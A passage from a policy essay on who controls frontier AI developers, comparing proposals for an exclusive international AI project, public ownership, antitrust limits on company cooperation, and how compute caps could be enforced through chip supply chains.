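*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the founders vote their special share. If a majority of them agree, they cast its 50.1 per cent of the votes as a block. If they can't agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. Four of the seven founders can therefore decide most shareholder votes. By Lichtenberg's figures, the seven together own only about a tenth of the company, and they could give nearly all of that away without losing control. The special share disappears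 once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

Anthropic tells investors that they generally won't be able to affect any vote. Most of the shares Amazon and Google hold carry no votes.

The trust is the main internal check on the founders, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that it has no authority over daily management or strategy, so its influence comes mainly from choosing directors. The trustees also choose their own successors, and the agreement that governs the trust isn't public, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). In early October the trust was entitled to four of the board's seven seats but had left one empty, so its directors made up only half of the board, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

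Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule its trust. He expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, and he thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Its four current members include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, a national security expert and a Harvard physicist. They may be excellent choices, but voters had no say in their appointment.

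On paper, MacAskill's joint project would have better internal checks than Anthropic does. Six elected governments would have to approve a major decision, while most shareholder votes at Anthropic need the approval of four founders. Citizens could vote out their own government's representatives, but they can't remove an Anthropic founder or trustee. MAGIC's advocates can't claim the same advantage because they haven't set voting rules.

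The stronger checks on Anthropic are external. OpenAI and Google sell competing models, and their researchers can test Anthropic's. Customers and staff can leave. Anthropic also relies on other companies for its computers. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Broadcom supplies it with equipment, offers to lend it money towards the payments, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November. US law made Anthropic publish its control structure before it could sell shares to the public. The government can also give Anthropic direct orders, as it did in June when it made the company cut off foreign users of one of its models.

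Those checks would also weaken if Anthropic got far enough ahead. Competitors couldn't test what they didn't understand, and customers would have no better supplier. Hadshar and Davidson would try to prevent that by requiring the leading developer to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It might also have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best, which would limit its lead. These rules don't require a merger, but a government would have to be willing to enforce them.

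The state's power to take over the company is the check most likely to survive. A takeover might stop four founders from ruling the world, but it would leave one government in control of the most powerful AI. MacAskill designed his international project to avoid that outcome. The risk of it is also the strongest reason to plan how to share control before any government feels it has to act.

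## What would happen to today's AI companies?

A single project would need the researchers, chips and know-how that a handful of companies now have. Governments could ban the companies from frontier work and recruit their staff. They could instead hire the companies as contractors, or merge them into one body, perhaps by taking ownership of them.

| Route | Staff | Chips | Models | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
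| Shut the companies out (MAGIC) | MAGIC recruits the best | Companies keep theirs for permitted work | MAGIC makes all new frontier models | Member states share MAGIC's gains |
| Hire them (Intelsat for AGI) | Stay with the contractor | In the project's data centres | Belong to the project | Go to shareholders, possibly including the contractor |
| Merge them (Brundage) | Join a common effort | Members pool them | Shared | Left open |
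| Take half into public ownership (Sanders) | Stay | Stay | Stay | Half belong to a public fund |

### Shutting the companies out

Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC to attract the best researchers because nobody else could offer them the same computing power or let them do the same work. The companies would keep their chips but could use them to train only smaller models.

It is less clear what would happen to the frontier models these companies have already trained. MAGIC's limit applies to training, so a company might be free to go on selling its existing models. The ban could even help it for a while, because it would no longer have to pay for the next model and no newcomer could legally train one to match. The companion draft treaty also forbids anyone to possess or use a system above the limit, which would end most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business. It would do less damage to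 Big Tech companies such as Google, which would lose its frontier models but keep search, advertising and cloud computing.

### The cost of displacing them

OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. *Fortune* (2026) put Anthropic's at nearly $47 billion in May. *The Next Web* reported that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, on revenue of $10 billion.

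Investment is larger still. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November, according to the news agency Xinhua. About 93 per cent came from data centres, so their owners spent roughly $108 billion with one supplier in three months.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab* values half the shares of the seven largest AI companies at about $2.5 trillion. It predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each be worth over $1 trillion once they go public. At that price, investors would be paying about 20 times OpenAI's yearly revenue, even though it loses money, because they expect future profits. An exclusive project would take those profits away.

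Whether governments would owe AI companies compensation depends partly on how they set up the joint project. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and a treaty can't override that. Seizing a company's shares or data centres would fairly clearly count as taking property, but it is harder to say whether forbidding a company to train a model would.

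*AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) describes the tests courts use to decide whether a regulation is a taking. The paper covers laws that force companies to disclose secrets, but the tests would matter for a ban too. A rule that destroys all of a property's economic value can count as a taking automatically, though judges disagree about whether this applies beyond land. For lesser losses, courts consider how far the value fell, what investors could reasonably have expected, and whether the rule resembles an ordinary seizure. Model weights probably count as property because they are trade secrets, which the Supreme Court has protected since 1984. A ban on possessing existing weights would make them worthless to a company, while a limit on future training would let the company keep them.

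Governments would have some defences. They can sometimes take property without payment in an emergency, and American states have more freedom when they protect public health. Musser also advises legislators to set up a procedure for claiming compensation. An appeals court struck down a Massachusetts tobacco ingredients law that had no such procedure, while the Supreme Court accepted a pesticide law that sent compensation claims to arbitration.

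An arbitrator would still have to choose a price. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, of which $800 billion reflects hopes of building AGI. If governments paid the full market price, they would be paying for expected profits from a product they considered too dangerous to build. If they valued the company as though the ban already existed, investors would lose $800 billion. A promise to pay in full could also encourage investors to put more money into AI companies during the treaty negotiations, which would speed up the race.

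Hausenloy and colleagues don't discuss compensation. Since the leading companies are American, American taxpayers could pay most of it unless the treaty divided the cost among the members.

### Hiring them

MacAskill's plan, written for Forethought, avoids much of this cost by having the project hire one or more of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Researchers would stay with their current employers, which could help with recruitment because some of the best might not want to work for a government. The project would own whatever the companies produced for it, including the models.

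The companies could still do very well. They could buy non-voting shares in the project and receive part of its profits. The draft treaty invites only companies worth more than $1 trillion to buy in, which would exclude nearly every start-up. The members could also vote to give a company the project's intellectual property and the right to sell products based on it, even though governments had paid for the training.

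A contractor could become almost impossible to replace. Other developers would need the project's permission to train frontier models, so after a few years only the contractor's engineers might have recent experience training them. Owning the weights wouldn't solve this. Musser notes that progress in AI comes less from patentable inventions than from know-how, careful work on data and good management, and most of that would stay with the contractor's staff. MacAskill would require a two-thirds vote to choose the contractor, but a vote to dismiss it would achieve little if nobody else could do the work.

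The project could keep two contractors working at all times, or write the contract so that it can take over the contractor's staff. MacAskill's plan permits several contractors but doesn't require them. Hiring today's companies as contractors is therefore the route most likely to make them permanent suppliers.

The contractor might also refuse some of the work. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, against Anthropic. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and Hegseth wanted the technology on the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's refusal looks like a useful check on a government, but in a joint project it would let a private company overrule elected governments, which is what critics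 of Big Tech object to.

*Soft Nationalization* uses its title for this sort of pressure, where a government increases its control over companies without owning them.

### May the companies merge or cooperate?

The companies might also combine voluntarily. OpenAI's 2018 charter made a similar promise, that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years as a typical trigger.

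In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) examined whether this "Assist Clause" would be legal in the European Union, which prohibits companies from making agreements that restrict competition. They thought OpenAI could safely make such a promise alone. But if rivals reached an understanding to do the same, the understanding itself could break the law, even if no company ever had to keep its promise. The maximum fine is 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, or about $5 billion for OpenAI at its present size.

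EU competition law exempts some joint research. The companies would have to show that their agreement brings real benefits, that consumers get a fair share of them, that a less restrictive agreement couldn't achieve them, and that enough competition remains. Hua and Belfield saw two problems. First, competition law normally assumes that rivalry improves products, so the companies would need evidence that racing makes AI less safe. Second, they would face what Hua and Belfield called a "catch-22", because an agreement that leaves out more rivals is more likely to be legal but does less to stop the race. A private agreement that included every frontier developer would almost certainly fail the requirement that enough competition remain.

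American law may be stricter. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts usually weigh the good and bad effects of an agreement between competitors, but automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output. A joint pause could look like one of those. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, would also help a prosecutor prove that an agreement existed.

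A safety defense might not protect the companies in an antitrust case. An association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of engineers' work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument outright. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic when the danger is a catastrophe that would hurt people who never bought the product. But he expects company lawyers to advise against the risk, since a company that lost could owe three times the damage it caused.

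### What officials have said since

The legal position has become less certain since 2021. In late 2024 the US competition agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between rivals. Just Security says this made the companies' lawyers more cautious. The agencies began a public inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

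AI companies then asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The response was hostile, judging by the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more safety regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

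Some officials see rivalry between AI companies as a good thing, and a government that agrees has little reason to create a monopoly. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, said in March that America was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs", as Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports. The EU's antitrust chief has argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

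A September lawsuit has already accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

The Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) is narrower. It would let companies share information and make agreements solely to reduce certain security risks, such as backdoors hidden in a model, so it would give them little basis for a merger.

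### Agreement or law?

Almost all of these difficulties concern private agreements. Felstead points out that if Congress ordered developers to stop at a certain level of capability, obeying would plainly not be a conspiracy. The same should hold for an exclusive project if a law gave it all frontier work, because the companies would have nothing left to agree on. A treaty alone might not be enough, because it would probably need national laws, and an EU law in Europe, to bind companies.

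The companies would be at legal risk until those laws exist. The merger Brundage proposes would rely partly on contracts that take effect only once enough companies have signed. On Hua and Belfield's reading of EU law, companies could be in breach as soon as they signed, even before the contracts took effect. Governments that want a gradual merger would therefore have to legislate before the companies sign, or at least give them a specific exemption.

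### Public ownership

Many proposals for public ownership appeared in 2026, but the best developed covers only the United States and would keep the companies separate. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to take half the shares of every sizeable American AI company as a one-time tax. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* gives his reasons, which are that AI rests on the collective knowledge of humanity, that the public should share the wealth, and that Americans must be able to slow AI down.

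According to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in yearly AI sales, including those that run data centres. A company such as Google would have 90 days to separate its AI business from the rest. Seven commissioners would vote the public's shares. The president would nominate them from a list Congress supplies, and no more than four could belong to one party.

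The fund would pay out 5 per cent of its value each year. Sanders estimates that it would hold $7 trillion, which would give each American just over $1,000 a year. If it held only the $2.5 trillion in the *Washington Examiner*'s narrower count, each would get about $365. The summary doesn't explain where the cash would come from while companies such as OpenAI make losses. The fund might have to sell shares, which would shrink the public's stake.

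The bill might have some of the same effects as creating a single developer, although it wouldn't create one. One commission would hold half of every leading company, so it would gain little when one overtook another and could press them all to slow down. It might not always succeed. Anthropic's founders, for example, control most votes through one special share, which would be hard to split.

Sanders's proposal draws on work by the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz. *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms* (Avi-Yonah, 2026) explains that they would have the government receive shares instead of ordinary corporate tax, mainly to cover the costs of mass layoffs. OpenAI has floated a much smaller version. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) reports that Sam Altman suggested 5 per cent of each leading company. A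 stake of that size would give the public some money but very little control.

Others would go further and nationalize the companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't own. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if investors lose faith in them. Waiting for that would make compensation far cheaper, but it would leave the companies in private hands for as long as they succeeded.

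The law professor Ilya Somin argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) that the Sanders bill is unconstitutional because it would take half a company's shares without payment. The Supreme Court once found a taking when New York made a landlord give up a small part of a roof for a cable box. In Somin's view, calling the seizure a tax doesn't make it constitutional, because one of its main aims is control. He also asks Sanders's supporters whether they would want Donald Trump to control the AI industry, and says that a government monopoly would make dangerous AI more dangerous.

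The constitutional objection is strong, but governments could meet it by paying for the shares. Somin's worry about who would be in charge is harder to answer within one country. The commission's party limit would help a little, but a president would still nominate all seven members. A joint project would divide control among several governments. They would also have to divide the money, and the United States would be reluctant to give shares to Britain or Japan after promising every American $1,000 a year from the fund.

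## Could an exclusive right be agreed and enforced?

A joint project would be exclusive only if governments could stop everyone else from training frontier models, whether they shut the AI companies out, hire them or merge them. The best way for governments to do this is to control the chip supply. Inspectors could probably catch anyone trying to train a model as large as the biggest of 2025, but a limit as low as MAGIC's would be much harder to enforce. Any scheme would also need the help of the United States, which currently rejects international control of AI altogether.

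### From the factory to the data centre

Enforcement would begin with the companies that make the chips. Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. Because there are so few suppliers, a handful of governments could require a record of every advanced chip before it left the factory. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry for this purpose.

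Inspectors would then check that the chips were where their owners claimed. Large sites are hard to hide, and Epoch AI already tracks them through satellite images and building permits. One of the largest, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. By Epoch AI's figures, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so inspectors could reach most of it through five owners.

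Enforcers would have to watch more than the AI developers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that Google's and Meta's AI laboratories used roughly another 15 per cent. More than half of the world's AI computing power was therefore used for other work, such as recommending videos, and its owners could switch many of those chips to training a model.

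Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were computing. Cloud providers and developers could report their large training runs, and software might confirm the size of a run without revealing the data or the model's design. Sastry and colleagues also describe controls inside the hardware. Manufacturers could limit the fast connections between chips so that nobody could join thousands of them into a large cluster. A chip could stop working unless a regulator renewed its permission, or a large run could require digital keys from several parties. Some of the tools Sastry and colleagues discuss are in trials, while others still need basic research.

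A government can punish a company fairly simply, by fining it or closing its data centres, but a country is harder to punish. Other members could refuse to sell it chips, though its existing chips would work for years, and the refusal would matter less if the country learned to make its own. The United States would be especially hard to punish, since American firms design most of the chips. Taiwan could withhold chip manufacturing and the Netherlands could withhold chipmaking machines, but both rely on American support. China could restrict exports of rare earths, the metals used in much electronic equipment, as it did in 2025 during a dispute over tariffs. The penalties would therefore work best against the countries least able to build frontier AI.

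### How low is 10²⁴ FLOP?

When the MAGIC proposal came out, its limit on training computation was already far below what frontier models used. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 21 times the limit.

| Model | Released | Estimated training FLOP | Multiple of MAGIC's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, smallest version | 2024 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 2024 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
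| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 150 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |

The figure for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Epoch AI inferred some of its other estimates from models' test scores, a method that is typically wrong by a factor of about two. A model estimated to be 500 times over the limit would still be far over it after an error of that size.

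Grok 4's training run is the largest Epoch AI has estimated, so the training compute of the leading models of 2026 is uncertain. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, the largest run a year after Grok 4 would have used 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 2,500 times the limit. But growth may have slowed. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips. This would leave a company far fewer chips to serve customers and try out ideas.

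The limit looks even lower when measured in hardware. A single H100 would take roughly 694,000 hours to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, costing about $1.4 million at $2 an hour. A thousand chips would take 29 days, and the New Carlisle data centre about an hour. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of over 225 GPT-4-sized training runs a month by the end of 2027. At that rate, the site could reach MAGIC's limit every nine minutes.

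Someone willing to wait a year could pass it with 80 chips. These would fit in ten ordinary AI servers and draw about 125 kilowatts at New Carlisle's power use per chip, little enough to hide in a commercial building. Matching Grok 4 in a year would take about 40,000 chips and over 60 megawatts, as much as a small city uses. Inspectors would probably find the larger project but miss the smaller one.

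MAGIC's advocates can reply that a low limit leaves a margin of safety if someone cheats. A developer who secretly trained a model with twice the permitted compute would still be far behind the frontier of 2025. That is an advantage over a higher limit such as 10²⁶ FLOP, where a similar breach could produce one of the world's most capable models. But the margin shrinks as algorithms improve.

### What better algorithms do to a fixed limit

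Suppose that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third every year. This assumed rate is close to the tenfold fall in training costs every two years that Ho and colleagues cite, though part of that fall comes from cheaper chips.

At that rate, the computation needed to train a model as capable as GPT-4 would fall below MAGIC's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three years. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so a company could have trained an equally capable model within the limit by the end of 2025. A model as capable as Grok 4 would come within the limit after 5.7 years, in early 2031. If the computation needed only halved each year, this would take 4.4 years for GPT-4 and nine years for Grok 4.

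Developers also differ in how much they can do with the same amount of computation, so a limit on FLOP restrains an inefficient developer far more than an efficient one. Epoch AI tested its method of estimating training computation from test scores on DeepSeek-V2. The estimate was 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the model had actually used 1.0 × 10²⁴, which means it did as well on the tests as a typical model trained with nearly five times as much computation.

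Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore lower the limit over time. To keep prohibiting the same abilities, the limit would have to fall as fast as the computation they require:

| Years after the limit takes effect | Limit (FLOP) | H100 chip-hours to reach it | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 694,000 | $1.4 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 231,000 | $460,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 26,000 | $51,000 |
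| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 2,900 | $5,700 |

After five years, the limit would be so low that someone with a single eight-chip server could break the law in 15 days. Officials would then have to supervise universities, small businesses and some hobbyists. Sastry and colleagues advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy, but the falling limit would eventually make that impossible. The number of developers affected would also be hard to predict. Epoch AI warns that at 10²³ FLOP the number of published models could easily be four times its projections, which count only notable models.

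The best reply is that the ban itself would slow the improvement. Algorithms have improved quickly because several rich companies employ thousands of researchers and give them chips for large experiments. If most of that work stopped and MAGIC kept its own methods secret, the computation needed for a given level of ability might fall by only a third each year. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would then keep Grok 4's abilities out of reach for about 15 years. How long the limit stays useful therefore depends heavily on how much research continues outside the project, which governments can't track as they can track chips.

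### Scattered chips and finished models

A developer might also try to avoid inspectors by spreading a run over several sites. *A Narrow Path* relies partly on this being inefficient, but companies already do it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, across multiple clusters. Those companies could pay for very fast links between their buildings. A secret developer would probably have slower connections and lose time moving data, but at MAGIC's limit it wouldn't need many sites. Ten rooms with eight chips each would have enough computing power for a year-long run if the connections worked well. A chip registry would help more than satellite images, because inspectors could ask what had happened to any 80 chips missing from the record.

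Limits on training also don't cover what developers do with a model afterwards. They can train it further on a narrow task, connect it to software tools, or let it compute for longer before it answers. Epoch AI declines to estimate the size of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their test scores because those models gain so much from the extra computation they use when answering. For the same reason, regulators could no longer judge a model's capability from its training FLOP. Longer computation is also becoming cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task.

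The law would at least need to count all the computation used to produce a model, across every training run. Otherwise a company could train a model to just below the limit, declare it finished, and start a new run from the same weights.

Existing models are a harder problem. Anyone can download the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 after training it with about 38 times the computation MAGIC would permit. A law could forbid people to keep such a model, but officials couldn't find every copy, so a new limit couldn't return the world to the models of 2022. Improving an existing model also takes far less computation than training a new one.

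### The Baruch Plan, CERN and Intelsat

The Baruch Plan is the closest precedent for an exclusive international right to a dangerous technology. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all dangerous atomic work, beginning with uranium mines. The authority would license and inspect all other atomic work. Punishment would be guaranteed for countries that broke the rules, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it.

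The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working, while the Soviet Union wanted atomic weapons banned and existing ones destroyed before any inspections. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto in an organisation where the United States could usually win a vote. As Moscow saw it, the plan would have opened Soviet mines and factories to foreign inspectors while the Americans kept their bombs and their knowledge of how to make more. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

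The United States and China would face a similar dispute under MAGIC over whether American companies had to delete their best models before or after Chinese data centres admitted inspectors. MAGIC has the advantage that a halt would restrain both countries before either had built superintelligence, whereas the United States already had the bomb in 1946. But American companies would still keep everything they had learned, and Baruch's experience suggests that a promise to share it later wouldn't satisfy China.

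CERN succeeded partly because it avoided this problem. Governments wanted particle accelerators too expensive for any one European country, but nobody needed protection from a rival accelerator, so a legal monopoly would have served no purpose. CERN's founding convention bars CERN from military work and requires it to publish its results. Member countries went on building their own accelerators, as Germany did at the DESY laboratory in Hamburg, and the Americans and Soviets had laboratories too.

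The researcher and blogger Seifert argues that American officials supported CERN partly to draw West Germany into European cooperation and to slow the spread of nuclear weapons by keeping scientists busy with accelerators instead of reactors. Seifert calls this account "a patchwork of inferences", so it is weak evidence about the officials' motives. But CERN did leave out the most dangerous part of nuclear research, while a frontier AI project would be built around the most dangerous part of AI research. Even with that part of nuclear research excluded, CERN's twelve founding countries took almost four and a half years from the first public proposal, in December 1949, to finish ratifying their agreement.

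Intelsat, which MacAskill takes as his model, is a more encouraging example. According to Forethought, negotiations began after the US Congress passed a satellite law in August 1962, and the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed an interim agreement in 1964. The Americans had a large technical lead and chose a small group of partners to save time. They received 60.1 per cent of the votes, with a guarantee that their share would never fall below 50.5 per cent, but important decisions also needed votes from some of their allies. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. They accepted American terms in return for a promise to renegotiate later.

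The interim agreement ruled out separate regional systems, so for a few years Intelsat's members had something like an exclusive project. But the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent and included a procedure for setting up separate systems. The Soviet Union had launched a small rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intelsat faced competition from domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Its members privatised it in 2001.

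Intelsat had a near-monopoly for over a decade, and a similar period might be long enough for a joint project to make AI much safer. But Intelsat kept its position mainly because others couldn't yet compete, and armed forces set up their own satellite systems during that time. A few military satellites did Intelsat no harm, but an exemption for military AI would defeat the purpose of an exclusive project, since armed forces are among the developers most likely to race.

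China is also in a stronger position than Europe was in 1964. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Chinese chips and has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If Colossus 2 is at least as powerful as New Carlisle, the Huawei site could pass MAGIC's limit in about 14 hours. The Americans could probably agree terms with their allies as quickly as they did over satellites, but China could refuse and keep developing its own AI.

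### What governments wanted in 2026

In September 2026, governments discussed AI at the United Nations more than ever before. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) counts 128 of 194 speeches that mentioned it, compared with five delegations four years earlier. But the country that would have to give up the most was firmly against a treaty.

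On 22 September President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to create a "globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). He said he wouldn't "stifle growth" of something bigger than the industrial revolution (Xinhua, 2026, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*). He also announced that American documents would call the technology "super intelligence" and said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" (Fox News, quoted in Stan, 2026, *Trump tells the UN that AI is now ‘super intelligence’*). A leader who believes this has no reason to share a lead with China. Trump had resisted calls for a slowdown because it would help China catch up (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*).

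The speech reflected an established position. In February the White House adviser Michael Kratsios had told a summit in New Delhi that AI couldn't lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). An exclusive project would involve both a bureaucracy and centralised control.

China's public position is friendlier to international institutions but gives little support to MAGIC. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, the state news agency Xinhua reports in *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He also criticised exclusive "small circles" that force countries to choose sides, an objection that applies to any project founded by the United States and its allies, including MacAskill's. Fu said that each country has the right to choose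 its own AI technology, and he encouraged open-source development. A secret laboratory with a worldwide monopoly would conflict with both. China has also promoted its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

China has something to gain from a halt. It has less computing power than the United States, so a limit on everyone would constrain it less and would stop the Americans from pulling further ahead. But enforcement through the chip supply would look much like the American export controls that China already opposes. American negotiators kept those controls out of the September talks on AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

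Other countries were divided. 尚 and 谭 (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* that France's foreign minister asked governments to write common rules within the United Nations and said AI's abilities should grow no faster than people's capacity to control the risks. Russia's representative said each country should decide its own controls. France would gain influence from common rules because it has only a small share of frontier AI. Russia would lose some freedom of action under them and has few leading developers to restrain.

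Smaller countries have the most to gain from a joint project but generally the least power to create one. Those that supply the chip industry, such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, have more leverage. They could make their cooperation conditional on a seat in the project, although the United States might retaliate.

After a three-day summit in September, Washington and Beijing made a much narrower agreement to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). As of 17 November, the talks had not yet taken place, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports. With these basic details unsettled,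 the two countries are a long way from sharing a laboratory.

Amodei took a similarly gradual approach at the Security Council. He suggested starting with agreements every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and building systems that let countries assess frontier models and verify commitments (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). An exclusive project would need those systems too. A serious accident could quickly change governments' minds, and they could act sooner if inspectors already knew how to do the work.

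### If only some countries obey

The most likely exclusive project, at least at first, is one that the United States and its allies enforce at home while China stays out. American and European companies would stop frontier work, and the project would take over their staff and chips. It would control most of the world's AI computing power and have no Western competitor to expose its mistakes or sell people an alternative. But it would be racing China, which would give it a reason to hurry and an excuse to refuse outside inspection. The public would so face nearly all the risk of concentrated power while getting only part of the promised safety.

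Merging companies into rival national projects might not reduce the risk of disaster, and could increase it. In the simplest case of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by the hostility between them. If governments merge five companies with a hostility of 0.4 into two national projects that each regard the other's victory as a disaster, hostility rises to 1. The product is 2 before and after, so the chance of disaster stays at 50 per cent. If the companies' hostility was only 0.3, the merger would raise the chance from 33 to 50 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but rival states may well fear each other's victory more than companies such as Anthropic and Google do.

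The strongest argument for a partial monopoly is that a large enough lead would let the project slow down even without a complete one. If everyone outside it had 500 times less computing power and algorithms improved threefold a year, they would need almost six years to reach the project's present abilities. However, although China's largest known data centre using domestic chips is much less powerful than America's largest, Amodei estimates that the American lead rarely exceeds 6 to 12 months. A shortage of chips therefore seems to delay a capable rival less than this calculation implies. Spies could shorten the delay further by stealing the project's weights or methods.

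A worldwide treaty could also fail because companies or governments secretly broke it. Careful companies would obey it, so only people willing to break the law would do frontier work outside the project. They would be unlikely to report accidents or publish safety research, because either might expose them. A member government could cheat even more easily, since its scientists could apply what they learned from the joint project in a secret laboratory at home.

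Governments could reduce these risks by making the monopoly conditional. The treaty might give the project exclusive rights only after inspectors had accounted for nearly all advanced chips in every major AI country, and withdraw those rights if inspectors lost track of too many. Countries can start with a temporary agreement and rewrite it, as Intelsat's members did. But Intelsat bought its satellites from competing companies, which kept satellite makers in business. If a frontier AI monopoly ended after ten years, there might be no other organisation with the staff or experience to compete.

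## Why do some advocates now seek a ban instead?

A ban on superintelligence would bind every developer, including any laboratory governments set up together. Some safety advocates prefer a ban to an exclusive project because nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, and an international body wouldn't either. Others think governments are more likely to agree on a prohibition than on a shared laboratory. Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the MAGIC proposal, now campaigns for a ban.

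### Should a compute cap have an exception?

The forum commenter who objected to MAGIC's exemption from the compute cap argued that both a low cap and a high one would cause problems. If governments set the cap so low that exceeding it is plainly safe, countries will want to exceed it for their own important projects. If they set it high enough that exceeding it might be fatal, MAGIC can't safely exceed it either.

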